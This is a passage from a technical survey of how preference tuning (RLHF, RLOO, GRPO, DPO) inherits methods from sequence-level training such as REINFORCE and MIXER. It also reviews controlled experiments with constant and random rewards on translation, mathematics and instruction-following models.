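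Training on preferences does not inherently limit a model to the quality of its training examples. Even when two responses both surpass every example in the training data, a person may be able to tell which is better. RLHF can then reinforce the better one, if the policy produces such responses often enough for them to be sampled during training.

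## What did preference tuning keep from sequence-level training?

RLHF rewards a model for complete responses that it has written itself. By 2015, researchers in translation and captioning were training models this way, using metrics such as BLEU instead of a reward model. This method, called sequence-level training, addresses both faults that Ranzato and colleagues named, because the model trains on its own prefixes and the score covers the whole output. Preference tuning uses many of the same parts, but only some of them are documented as coming from sequence-level training.

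### REINFORCE for text

The oldest part is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a metric or reward model gives it a reward $r(y)$. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The formula uses the value of the reward but not its slope, so it works for metrics that aren't differentiable. The number $b$ is a *baseline*, which stands for the reward one would expect. It can be anything that does not depend on the sampled response, because its average effect is zero:

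$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers with equal probability, and their rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. Without a baseline, the update raises the model's raw score for the better answer by 0.30 when the model samples that answer and lowers it by 0.25 when it samples the other, so the score rises by 0.025 on average. If we subtract a baseline of 0.55 from each reward, the score rises by 0.025 in both cases.

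Ranzato and colleagues point out how close this is to teacher forcing. Let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities at some position, and let $\mathbf{1}(w)$ be a list with a one for token $w$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's raw scores are

$$\text{teacher forcing: } p - \mathbf{1}(y^*_t) \qquad\qquad \text{REINFORCE: } (r(y) - b)\,\big(p - \mathbf{1}(y_t)\big)$$

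REINFORCE replaces the reference token with the model's own token, so stale labels can't arise. Training makes that token more likely when $r(y) - b$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

### MIXER

REINFORCE alone did not work for text in 2015. Ranzato and colleagues never got it to converge in a reasonable time from a randomly initialized model, which faces about 10,000 possible words at every step and almost never writes a sentence worth rewarding. A model trained by teacher forcing on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50, which roughly means that it hesitated between 50 words instead of 10,000. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), therefore starts from such a model and brings in the reward gradually:

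1. Train with teacher forcing alone for 20 to 25 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, keep teacher forcing for all but the last two or three words of each text. The model writes those last words itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score of the whole text.
3. Let the model write two or three more words at the end, train for another five passes, and repeat until it writes the whole text.

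The baseline is a small linear model that predicts the reward from the network's hidden state at each position. The table compares MIXER with the two methods from earlier sections. All the models picked the most probable word at each step.

| Task and metric | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German-to-English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
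| Image captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

Scheduled sampling raised the translation score by 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 for MIXER, without changing the per-word loss. It lowered the summarization score, so MIXER's gain there probably comes more from the new objective. Ranzato and colleagues also tried keeping the per-word loss but feeding back a weighted blend of the model's most probable words, which lets gradients pass through the prefix. This added 0.03 points in translation and lowered the scores in summarization and image captioning.

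### Minimum risk training

MIXER learns from one sampled text at a time. In the same year, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained on many. For each source sentence their program samples up to 100 candidate translations, adds the reference translation, and gives each candidate in this set $S$ a weight:

$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

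Training then raises the weighted average of the candidates' BLEU scores. Differentiating that average gives

$$\alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y \mid x)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the weighted average itself. The method thus has a baseline built in, and each candidate competes with the others for the same sentence. The best setting was $\alpha = 0.005$, which makes the weights almost equal. A candidate 485 million times less probable than another gets a weight only about 10% lower.

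Minimum risk training, applied to a model first trained by teacher forcing, raised Chinese-to-English scores by up to 7.2 BLEU points. The gains were smaller for English to French (29.88 to 31.30) and English to German (16.45 to 18.02). Two people compared 100 Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred minimum risk training about 54% of the time and teacher forcing about 23%.

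Shen and colleagues note that their method can also start from a random model, though training then takes much longer. A random start probably works because the candidates always include the reference, so even an untrained model has one good translation to learn from, whereas REINFORCE uses only the model's own outputs.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) compared these methods on transformers in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, partly in response to a finding that a constant reward works about as well as a real one. They trained a German-to-English model on WMT15 translations, then adapted it to TED talks with BLEU as the reward. Their version of minimum risk training did not add the reference translation to the candidates.

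| Further training on TED talks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, running average of past rewards as baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five candidates | 27.08 |
| Teacher forcing on the reference translations | 29.38 |

Together, the baseline and the extra candidates improved results more than the reward alone had. But teacher forcing on the references worked even better, so reward training makes most sense when a developer can judge outputs but has no good examples to copy. When the starting model had already been trained on TED talks, no reward method gained more than 0.6 points with the same decoding settings.

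### The self-critical baseline

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) replaced MIXER's learned baseline with the reward of a caption generated by the model itself, so there is no second model to train. For each image, the model generates one caption by random sampling and another by always picking the most probable word (greedy decoding), as it would in use. The greedy caption's reward is the baseline, so training makes the sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy one.

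On one captioning model, teacher forcing scored 90.9 on CIDEr. MIXER without a baseline scored 101.9, MIXER with its learned baseline 104.9, and self-critical training 106.3. About 70% of the total gain therefore came from training on the metric, and the rest from better baselines. Rennie and colleagues also tried a separate baseline for each word, computed by completing the caption greedily from that point, but this brought no significant further gain.

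They then trained the same model on four different metrics. The table shows how much each score changed from its level under teacher forcing, which was 90.9 for CIDEr, 28.6 for BLEU-4, 52.3 for ROUGE-L and 24.1 for METEOR.

| Trained on | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU-4 | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
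| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rose most in the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr improved all four, but training on METEOR lowered the other three below their starting points. Ranzato and colleagues had seen the same thing in summarization, where MIXER trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below teacher forcing's 8.16. But MIXER trained on BLEU still beat teacher forcing on ROUGE-2, scoring 15.1 against 13.01, though it scored less than the 16.22 MIXER reached when trained on ROUGE-2.

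One possible reason is that ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the summary, so it doesn't directly penalize extra words, whereas BLEU measures how much of the summary matches the reference. A developer who tracked only ROUGE-2 would have missed the decline. Correcting the objective mismatch this way works only to the extent that the chosen score reflects what people want.

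### From one greedy caption to a group of responses

Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, states the line of descent in captioning outright. Self-critical training took REINFORCE from MIXER and discarded the learned baseline, and Luo then replaced the greedy caption with other samples. The program draws $K$ captions for an image and compares each with the average of the rest:

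$$b_k = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne k} r(y_j)$$

Luo credits this baseline to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende. With five captions per image, it raised a transformer's CIDEr score from 126.6 to 129.6 and made the gradients less noisy. Comparing each caption with only one other sample did slightly worse than the greedy baseline, because one sample is a poor estimate of the average.

Preference tuning uses the same formula. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to RLHF as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO and Luo's method both derive from REINFORCE, but *Back to Basics* credits the formula to *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) rather than to the captioning work.

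Ahmadian and colleagues wanted a simpler alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains a value network to predict the final reward from each unfinished response, much as MIXER's baseline did on a smaller scale. It also clips, or limits, updates that would change the policy too much. In their tests, clipping applied less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. On a summarization task, GPT-4 preferred RLOO's summaries to the reference summaries 77.9% of the time with four samples per prompt, compared with 70.7% for REINFORCE with a running-average baseline and 67.6% for PPO.

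In a dialogue test, RLOO's lead over PPO was much wider, at 64.1% to 32.0%, but the comparison may be unfair to PPO. PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO model may have been badly tuned.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also compares responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, every token of response $i$ gets the weight

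$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here the average includes the response itself, which makes less difference than it seems to. A little algebra gives

$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - b_i\big)$$

where $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline. Suppose one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. RLOO's weights are then 1 for the successful response and −0.33 for each of the others. Subtracting the group average gives 0.75 and −0.25, which are the same numbers times three quarters. Dividing by the standard deviation turns them into 1.73 and −0.58. Up to that division, GRPO's baseline is Luo's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, likewise describes the two estimates as closely related and locates the main practical differences in clipping and in how each method applies the KL penalty.

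However, this is a resemblance, not a stated derivation. *DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO as PPO without the value network, which is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. Another RLHF method, ReMax, typically uses the greedy response's reward as its baseline, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). This is the same as the self-critical baseline, but the survey traces it only to REINFORCE.

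| What the program compares a reward with | In sequence-level training | In preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A learned prediction at each prefix | MIXER | PPO |
| The reward of the greedy output | Self-critical training | ReMax |
| The average of the other samples | Luo's variant | RLOO |
| An average that includes the sample itself | Minimum risk training | GRPO |

GRPO kept PPO's way of correcting for changes in the policy since sampling, which is to reweight each token separately. *SLIME* (2026) describes this as potentially unstable for long responses. A later variant, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, uses the probability of the whole response instead, so the correction applies to the same unit as the reward.

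### From ranking losses to DPO

Sequence-level training can also be done without REINFORCE. A ranking loss trains the model to give higher probability to the better candidates among several for the same prompt, instead of weighting each sample by its reward. Ranzato and Auli, who had both worked on MIXER, and three colleagues compared older losses for whole outputs in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017). They found that the best results required both combining the sequence-level loss with a per-token one and using candidates generated by the current model. BRIO, a summarization method from 2022, ranked candidate summaries by ROUGE.

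DPO has the same form, with people's choices in place of ROUGE. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the RLHF objective, however, so the ranking losses are forerunners and not its stated source. Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, make the kinship explicit, calling RLHF and DPO "effectively sequence-level training techniques". Their own loss compares a reference response $y_1$ with $K-1$ generated or altered ones:

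$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\beta g_\theta(y_1)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\beta g_\theta(y_j)\big)}$$

$g_\theta$ is again the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. With $K = 2$, this is the DPO loss. Another version also ranks the alternatives by their similarity to the reference.

Feng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on instructions and had GPT-3.5 compare its answers with reference answers. The model won 50.5% of comparisons after further teacher forcing, 56.0% after training against its own samples, and 64.3% when the loss also ranked those samples. It won 55.5% after DPO, but the rejected responses were deliberately unhelpful ones from GPT-3.5, which probably taught the model little about its own faults. It won only 27.0% after parallel scheduled sampling, which is consistent with stale labels.

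Offline DPO still compares whole outputs but drops both conditions from 2017. Its loss has no separate likelihood term, and its candidates need not come from the current model.

### Likelihood first, and likelihood alongside

Preference tuning most completely kept MIXER's practice of starting reinforcement learning from a model already trained on example outputs. Kiegeland and Kreutzer expected every reward method they tested to fail from a random start, because no sampled translation would earn a reward. RLHF likewise begins with SFT. In a typical result, *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised an already fine-tuned model from 82.9% to 88.2% on school arithmetic problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition mathematics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes such gains over SFT alone as widely observed, and attributes them partly to the policy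 finding better responses than those in the examples.

Ahmadian and colleagues credit the three-stage RLHF procedure to a paper from OpenAI, not to MIXER, but they use the older work to explain why REINFORCE now succeeds. They count Ranzato and colleagues among those who found REINFORCE too noisy for text, and attribute those failures to random or weak starting models. A modern SFT model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its samples are mostly sensible and the updates are less erratic. Better likelihood training has therefore made some of the later techniques unnecessary.

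It is less clear that preference tuning kept the mixed loss. MIXER applied teacher forcing to the beginning of a text and REINFORCE to the end. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT included a version of RLHF that added the ordinary next-token loss on pretraining text. This resembles MIXER's mixture but applies the two losses to different texts. The KL penalty has a related effect, since it keeps the policy close to a model trained by likelihood. Both the added loss and the KL penalty have become less standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many programs that train reasoning models on checkable answers turn the penalty off.

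Some evidence still supports keeping likelihood in the mixture. Feng and colleagues trained models to continue Wikipedia articles and compared the continuations with the real text. The model trained with their contrastive loss alone won 45.5% of comparisons, while the teacher-forced model won 50.8%. A weighted average of the two models' parameters, with 90% of the weight on the teacher-forced model, won 53.8%. The rejected continuations used in training came from other articles, so they were easy to tell apart from the real ones, and the model could learn little from the contrastive loss.

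### What became of the gradual schedule

Ranzato and colleagues thought the gradual move from teacher forcing to reward was important for all three of their tasks. But Rennie and colleagues found that captioning models trained faster, with equal or better results, when they went straight from teacher forcing to reward training on whole captions. This held with both their own baseline and a learned one. RLOO and GRPO also skip the gradual schedule, and the policy generates complete responses from the first update after SFT.

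Captioning is an easy case for doing without a schedule, because captions are short and CIDEr gives partial credit. But a response to a long mathematics problem may earn a reward only if its final answer is correct. If all the responses in a group fail, every reward equals the average and GRPO's reward term contributes no gradient. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 6% of groups that size would contain a correct answer.

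Suppose the policy instead started from the first part of a correct solution and could finish it one time in ten. Then 99.9% of groups would contain a success. Shortening the supplied part in stages would recreate MIXER's schedule for the reason Ranzato and colleagues first gave, that a policy can't learn from successes it never samples. It would also share MIXER's limitation, because until the supplied part is gone, the model still practices partly on prefixes it did not write.

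## Do the gains come from the reward, or from making likely outputs likelier?

Sequence-level training and RLHF can improve a model's score in two ways. The intended way is through the reward, which is higher for good outputs than for bad ones. The other is by making the model's likely outputs likelier, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. An experimenter can separate the two effects by replacing the reward with one that contains no information and measuring how much of the gain remains. In a 2019 translation experiment, nearly all of the gain remained.

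### A constant reward in translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English transformer by teacher forcing and then continued with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward. The test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They repeated the REINFORCE stage with a reward of 1 for every output, and the score rose to 30.72.

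A constant reward gives an average gradient of zero, for the same reason that a baseline does, but the individual updates are not zero. Suppose a model gives word A a probability of 90% and word B 10%, and both earn a reward of 1. Sampling A raises A's raw score by 0.1 times the learning rate, and sampling B lowers it by 0.9 times the learning rate. These changes cancel over many samples, but nine updates in ten favor A. A translation model is rarely trained on the same prefix more than a few times, so it may never sample B and make the update that would cancel the others.

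Choshen and colleagues call this the *peakiness effect*. They measured it by entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer words. Training with the BLEU reward lowered the average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. They suggest that the effect also explains Caccia and colleagues' finding that a lower temperature can match the gains from adversarial training. Entropy fell while BLEU rose, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Sharpening every distribution equally would not change a greedy translation, because the most probable word would stay the most probable.

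Choshen and colleagues also simulated how hard it is for REINFORCE to make the right token the most probable. They took 1,000 next-token distributions from a real translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. The right token got a reward of 2, the other tokens among the ten most probable got 1, and the rest got 0. The learning rate was about 1,000 times the usual one. Even so, the right token became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose in a million updates. In the real system, when the right token wasn't already in first place, it was outside the top three about half the time.

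Their objection to minimum risk training is more theoretical. That method compares sampled candidates only with each other, and a small counterexample shows that this can miss the best average reward. Let a model with one parameter $\theta$ produce outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1-\theta-2\theta^2$, and let their rewards be 1, 0 and 0.5. The average reward is

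$$R(\theta) = \theta + 0.5\,(1 - \theta - 2\theta^2)$$

which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. With two candidates per update, minimum risk training settles at about 0.295 instead. The cost is tiny in this case, since the average reward is 0.5605 instead of 0.5625. The counterexample disproves a guarantee but doesn't show that the method does badly in practice.

### The reply from Kiegeland and Kreutzer

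Choshen and colleagues' model had little left to learn, because the reward training reused data from the first stage. Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore included a constant reward in their TED-talk experiments, with both a model already trained on such talks and one that had to adapt to them. The table shows the change in BLEU under beam search, and the rise in the top token's average probability for the model that had to adapt.

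| Reward training | BLEU, familiar domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top token's probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward of 1 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | +0.12 | +2.27 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | +0.18 | +3.15 | 88% |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | +0.28 | +4.18 | 95% |
| The same, at sampling temperature 0.95 | +0.39 | +4.51 | 95% |
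| Minimum risk training | +0.56 | +6.73 | 104% |

In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the distribution most but brought no improvement. The gain of 0.00 probably means that no later checkpoint beat the starting model, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that scores deteriorated at the usual learning rate. At a tenth of that rate, the constant reward raised BLEU by 0.09 on average. Peakiness therefore can't explain the gains of 2 to 7 points from informative rewards. The tiny gains in the familiar domain are consistent with Choshen and colleagues' result, which came from similar conditions.

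The table also shows the value of negative rewards. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline, training raises the probability of every sampled translation that scores above zero, and raises it more for better ones. Rescaling the reward or subtracting an average makes the model less likely to repeat below-average translations, which leaves more probability for words it has not sampled. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that a baseline also helped move correct words out of the lowest ranks.

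*Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a more recent comparison on a synthetic task, is consistent with this. GRPO, which lowers the probability of failed attempts, scored 10.9 percentage points higher than fine-tuning on the model's successful attempts alone. Fine-tuning with three rounds of fresh sampling closed 3.2 points of that gap. Negative rewards may explain some of the rest, though the two methods differ in other ways.

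Exploration helps only if some of the less likely outputs are good. In the familiar domain, a sampling temperature of 1.2 moved more correct words out of the lowest ranks. In the new domain, the same temperature lowered the final score from 22.62 to 21.58 BLEU, while a temperature of 0.8 raised it to 23.82. The model's outputs are noisier in an unfamiliar domain, so it probably learns more from its better outputs than from a wider range of bad ones.

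The baselines in RLOO and GRPO also cancel out equal rewards, so researchers who use these algorithms have to test with random rewards instead of a constant one.

### Random rewards in mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding answers by coin flip still raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1. With Llama and OLMo models, random rewards generally brought little improvement or reduced accuracy.

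Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, although it couldn't run any. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 35.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, so making a common behavior more common helps only if that behavior improves the model's answers.

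Random rewards strengthen and weaken the habit equally on average, so something else must favor it. Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability in each direction, a token at 90% has limits of 72% and 108%. Its probability can't reach the upper limit, so clipping never blocks increases, but updates that would lower it further have no effect once it falls below 72%. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to gain. Without clipping, random-reward runs improved or declined by chance.

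Other researchers dispute this explanation:

- **Clipping may be too weak.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) presents clipping under random rewards mainly as a way of changing entropy. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, another explanation is that stronger models gain from random rewards because more of their responses are right to begin with.
- **The model may have memorized the test.** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady gains.

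Neither explanation accounts for the results that Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, which a model can't have memorized. They also trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of general pretraining gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on which checkpoint had written the responses. The later checkpoint, which had begun training on more specialized data, gained 4.5 or 13.7 points. Both checkpoints trained on the same responses, so the accuracy of those responses can't explain the difference.

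Mao and colleagues also report a run whose score rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but it was the best of a group of 16 whose average gain was 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires knowing which answers are correct, so the average is the fairer measure of what random rewards achieve. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

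### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Even a correct reward might only make a model more reliable at what it can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better at $k = 1$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$.

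Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, though, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model can solve only A.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Distillation from a stronger teacher did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

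Later studies mostly agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from. The gains came from finishing within the token limit and answering correctly more consistently, and rarely from solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while after SFT it mainly made likely outputs likelier. However, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the crossover that Yue and colleagues saw.

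Training can narrow a model's range of outputs and still do more than make the likeliest ones likelier. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared reinforcement learning with a sampling method that only favors likely responses. On 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sampling responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model, which strongly favors likely responses, brought no consistent gain. On the easier MATH-500, this sampling raised accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 13.3 for reinforcement learning.

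Zhang and colleagues then generated answers with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing only the trained model's usual opening word, "Alright", gave an accuracy of 13.2%. Keeping that opening and using the base model's own most likely token at later disagreements gave 14.7%. On these problems, the trained model's advantage came largely from different token choices at a few important positions.

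Choshen and colleagues' simulation suggested that such reversals would be rare. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, give a more exact account of when they happen. They trained small models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer is the better choice after two failures. When the training data showed the switch in one in 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. None of 90 runs learned it when the data showed it in at most one in 232, and reinforcement learning cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half.

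The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts contained at least one success with the hammer. If one attempt succeeds this way with probability $p$ and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected number over $G$ similar groups is

$$G\,\big[1 - (1-p)^N\big]$$

About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch. With $p = 0.001$ and $N = 16$, a run has to sample about 2,200 groups in total to get that many. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the budget four to eight times larger, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which none had learned before. The policy can therefore learn the right action even when it ranks below second place, but this takes a larger budget, and the policy has to sample the action at least occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that a model may not need to have sampled a complete solution, because reinforcement learning can teach it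 to combine skills that it already has separately.

### The same test for preferences

The experiments in mathematics, code and puzzles use answers that a program can check. Preferences concern qualities such as helpfulness and tone, so those results can't show how much of preference tuning's benefit comes from the preferences. Applying the same kind of control to preference tuning can show this, and theory predicts the result.

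In RLHF, a constant reward $c$ makes the ideal policy equal to the reference model, because the factor $\exp(c/\beta)$ is the same for every response and $Z(x)$ cancels it. Any improvement over the SFT model would then have to come from imperfect optimization, such as the peakiness effect. For DPO, the equivalent is to choose the winner of each pair by a coin flip. If $m$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, the average loss on a pair becomes

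$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest at $m = 0$, where training has not changed the relative probability of the two responses. Training could still make both responses more or less probable together, and a model can memorize the coin flips in a small dataset, so the control would also reveal side effects of the training procedure.

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO on open-ended instructions with either scores from a reward model trained on preferences or, as a control, rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table gives average scores on five instruction-following benchmarks.

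| Starting model | Before training | Random reward | Preference-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 11.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 12.6 | 37.3 |

Random rewards produced 7% of the smaller model's gain in instruction following and 4% of the larger one's. On a mathematics benchmark, the smaller model improved from 54.0 to 59.7 with random rewards and to 59.6 with the reward model. A random reward can therefore raise a mathematics score while barely improving instruction following in the same run, although the larger model showed no such gain in mathematics. Jiang and colleagues ran this control on base models, which had much to learn about following instructions. Standard RLHF starts from an SFT model, where the gains are smaller and side effects could account for a larger share of them.

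In an older experiment that did start from SFT models, a very crude reward worked about as well as a reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model in PPO with a score for how close a response came to a target length. An automated judge compared the results with the SFT model's responses on three datasets. Standard PPO won 58%, 58% and 63% of comparisons, and PPO with the length score won 56%, 59% and 64%. Picking the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48%, 57% and 52%, so the gains didn't come simply from the judge favoring longer responses. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by preventing the model from reaching the target length with repetitive text.

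The length score is a control that still carries some information about preferences, because people often prefer longer answers. The experiment shows that a developer can't infer from a higher win rate that the reward model has learned anything subtle about quality.

### Lost variety

Preference tuning can narrow a model's output even when the reward is perfectly informative. Suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$. The ideal policy is then $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely to produce the better one. A fall in variety therefore doesn't show that the reward was irrelevant, though a control run with a constant reward could.

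In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of preferences from the effect of unequal weights. They trained Qwen and Llama models on several human answers to each question, giving more weight to the answers people had voted for. As controls, they gave all answers equal weight, reversed the preferences, or shuffled the weights among the answers to each question.

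With weights that followed people's preferences, the models predicted preferences better but gave lower probability to unseen human answers. With randomly reassigned weights, the improvement in predicting preferences disappeared, but the probability of unseen human answers fell at least as much. So the improvement came from the information in the votes, while the drop in probability came from weighting some answers more than others.

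If two equally common answers shift to shares of 88% and 12%, the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.43 whichever answer gets the larger share.

Yuan and colleagues also tested DPO on a model that they had first fitted to human answers. DPO moved the model away from human answers, both in the probabilities it assigned and in the text it generated. This shift is related to lost variety but distinct from it, because a model can differ from people and still give varied answers. The researchers' attempts to make tuned models more humanlike give more direct evidence about variety. Asking a model to adopt different personas changed its average style but recovered less of the variation among people answering the same question. Training directly on human answers recovered more of both the style and the variation.

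The random-weight control comes closest to Choshen and colleagues' test, but it used weighted teacher forcing on a fixed set of answers, so the model never trained on its own text. Tests of noisy labels usually don't make the preference labels fully random. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), flipping 40% of the labels at random lowered a DPO model's accuracy at ranking responses from 63.3% to 57.0%. Those labels still favor the right answer, though, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure the quality of generated text. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) includes a 50% condition, but it randomizes labels for which preference is stronger and leaves the preferences intact.

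A fuller test would tune copies of one SFT model with three kinds of reward: the real reward, the same rewards shuffled among each prompt's responses, and a constant reward. Shuffling preserves the size and spread of the rewards, so it would show what the updates do when they favor responses at random. People would then compare the tuned models' outputs with those of the SFT model at its best sampling temperature.

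## Does learning from a fixed set of preferences bring exposure bias back?

Offline DPO brings back the prefix mismatch, because the model trains on stored responses and never continues its own text during training. But this mismatch probably explains little of what goes wrong with DPO. One well-documented failure occurs even when the model wrote the responses itself, and even when every response is a single word, so errors cannot accumulate. A better explanation is that a fixed set of pairs does not prevent the model from raising the probability of responses that nobody compared.

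### How DPO scores a stored response

As in teacher forcing, DPO computes each token's probability after a prefix from the stored response. Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the resulting loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta\,[g_\theta(y_l) - g_\theta(y_w)]\big)$$

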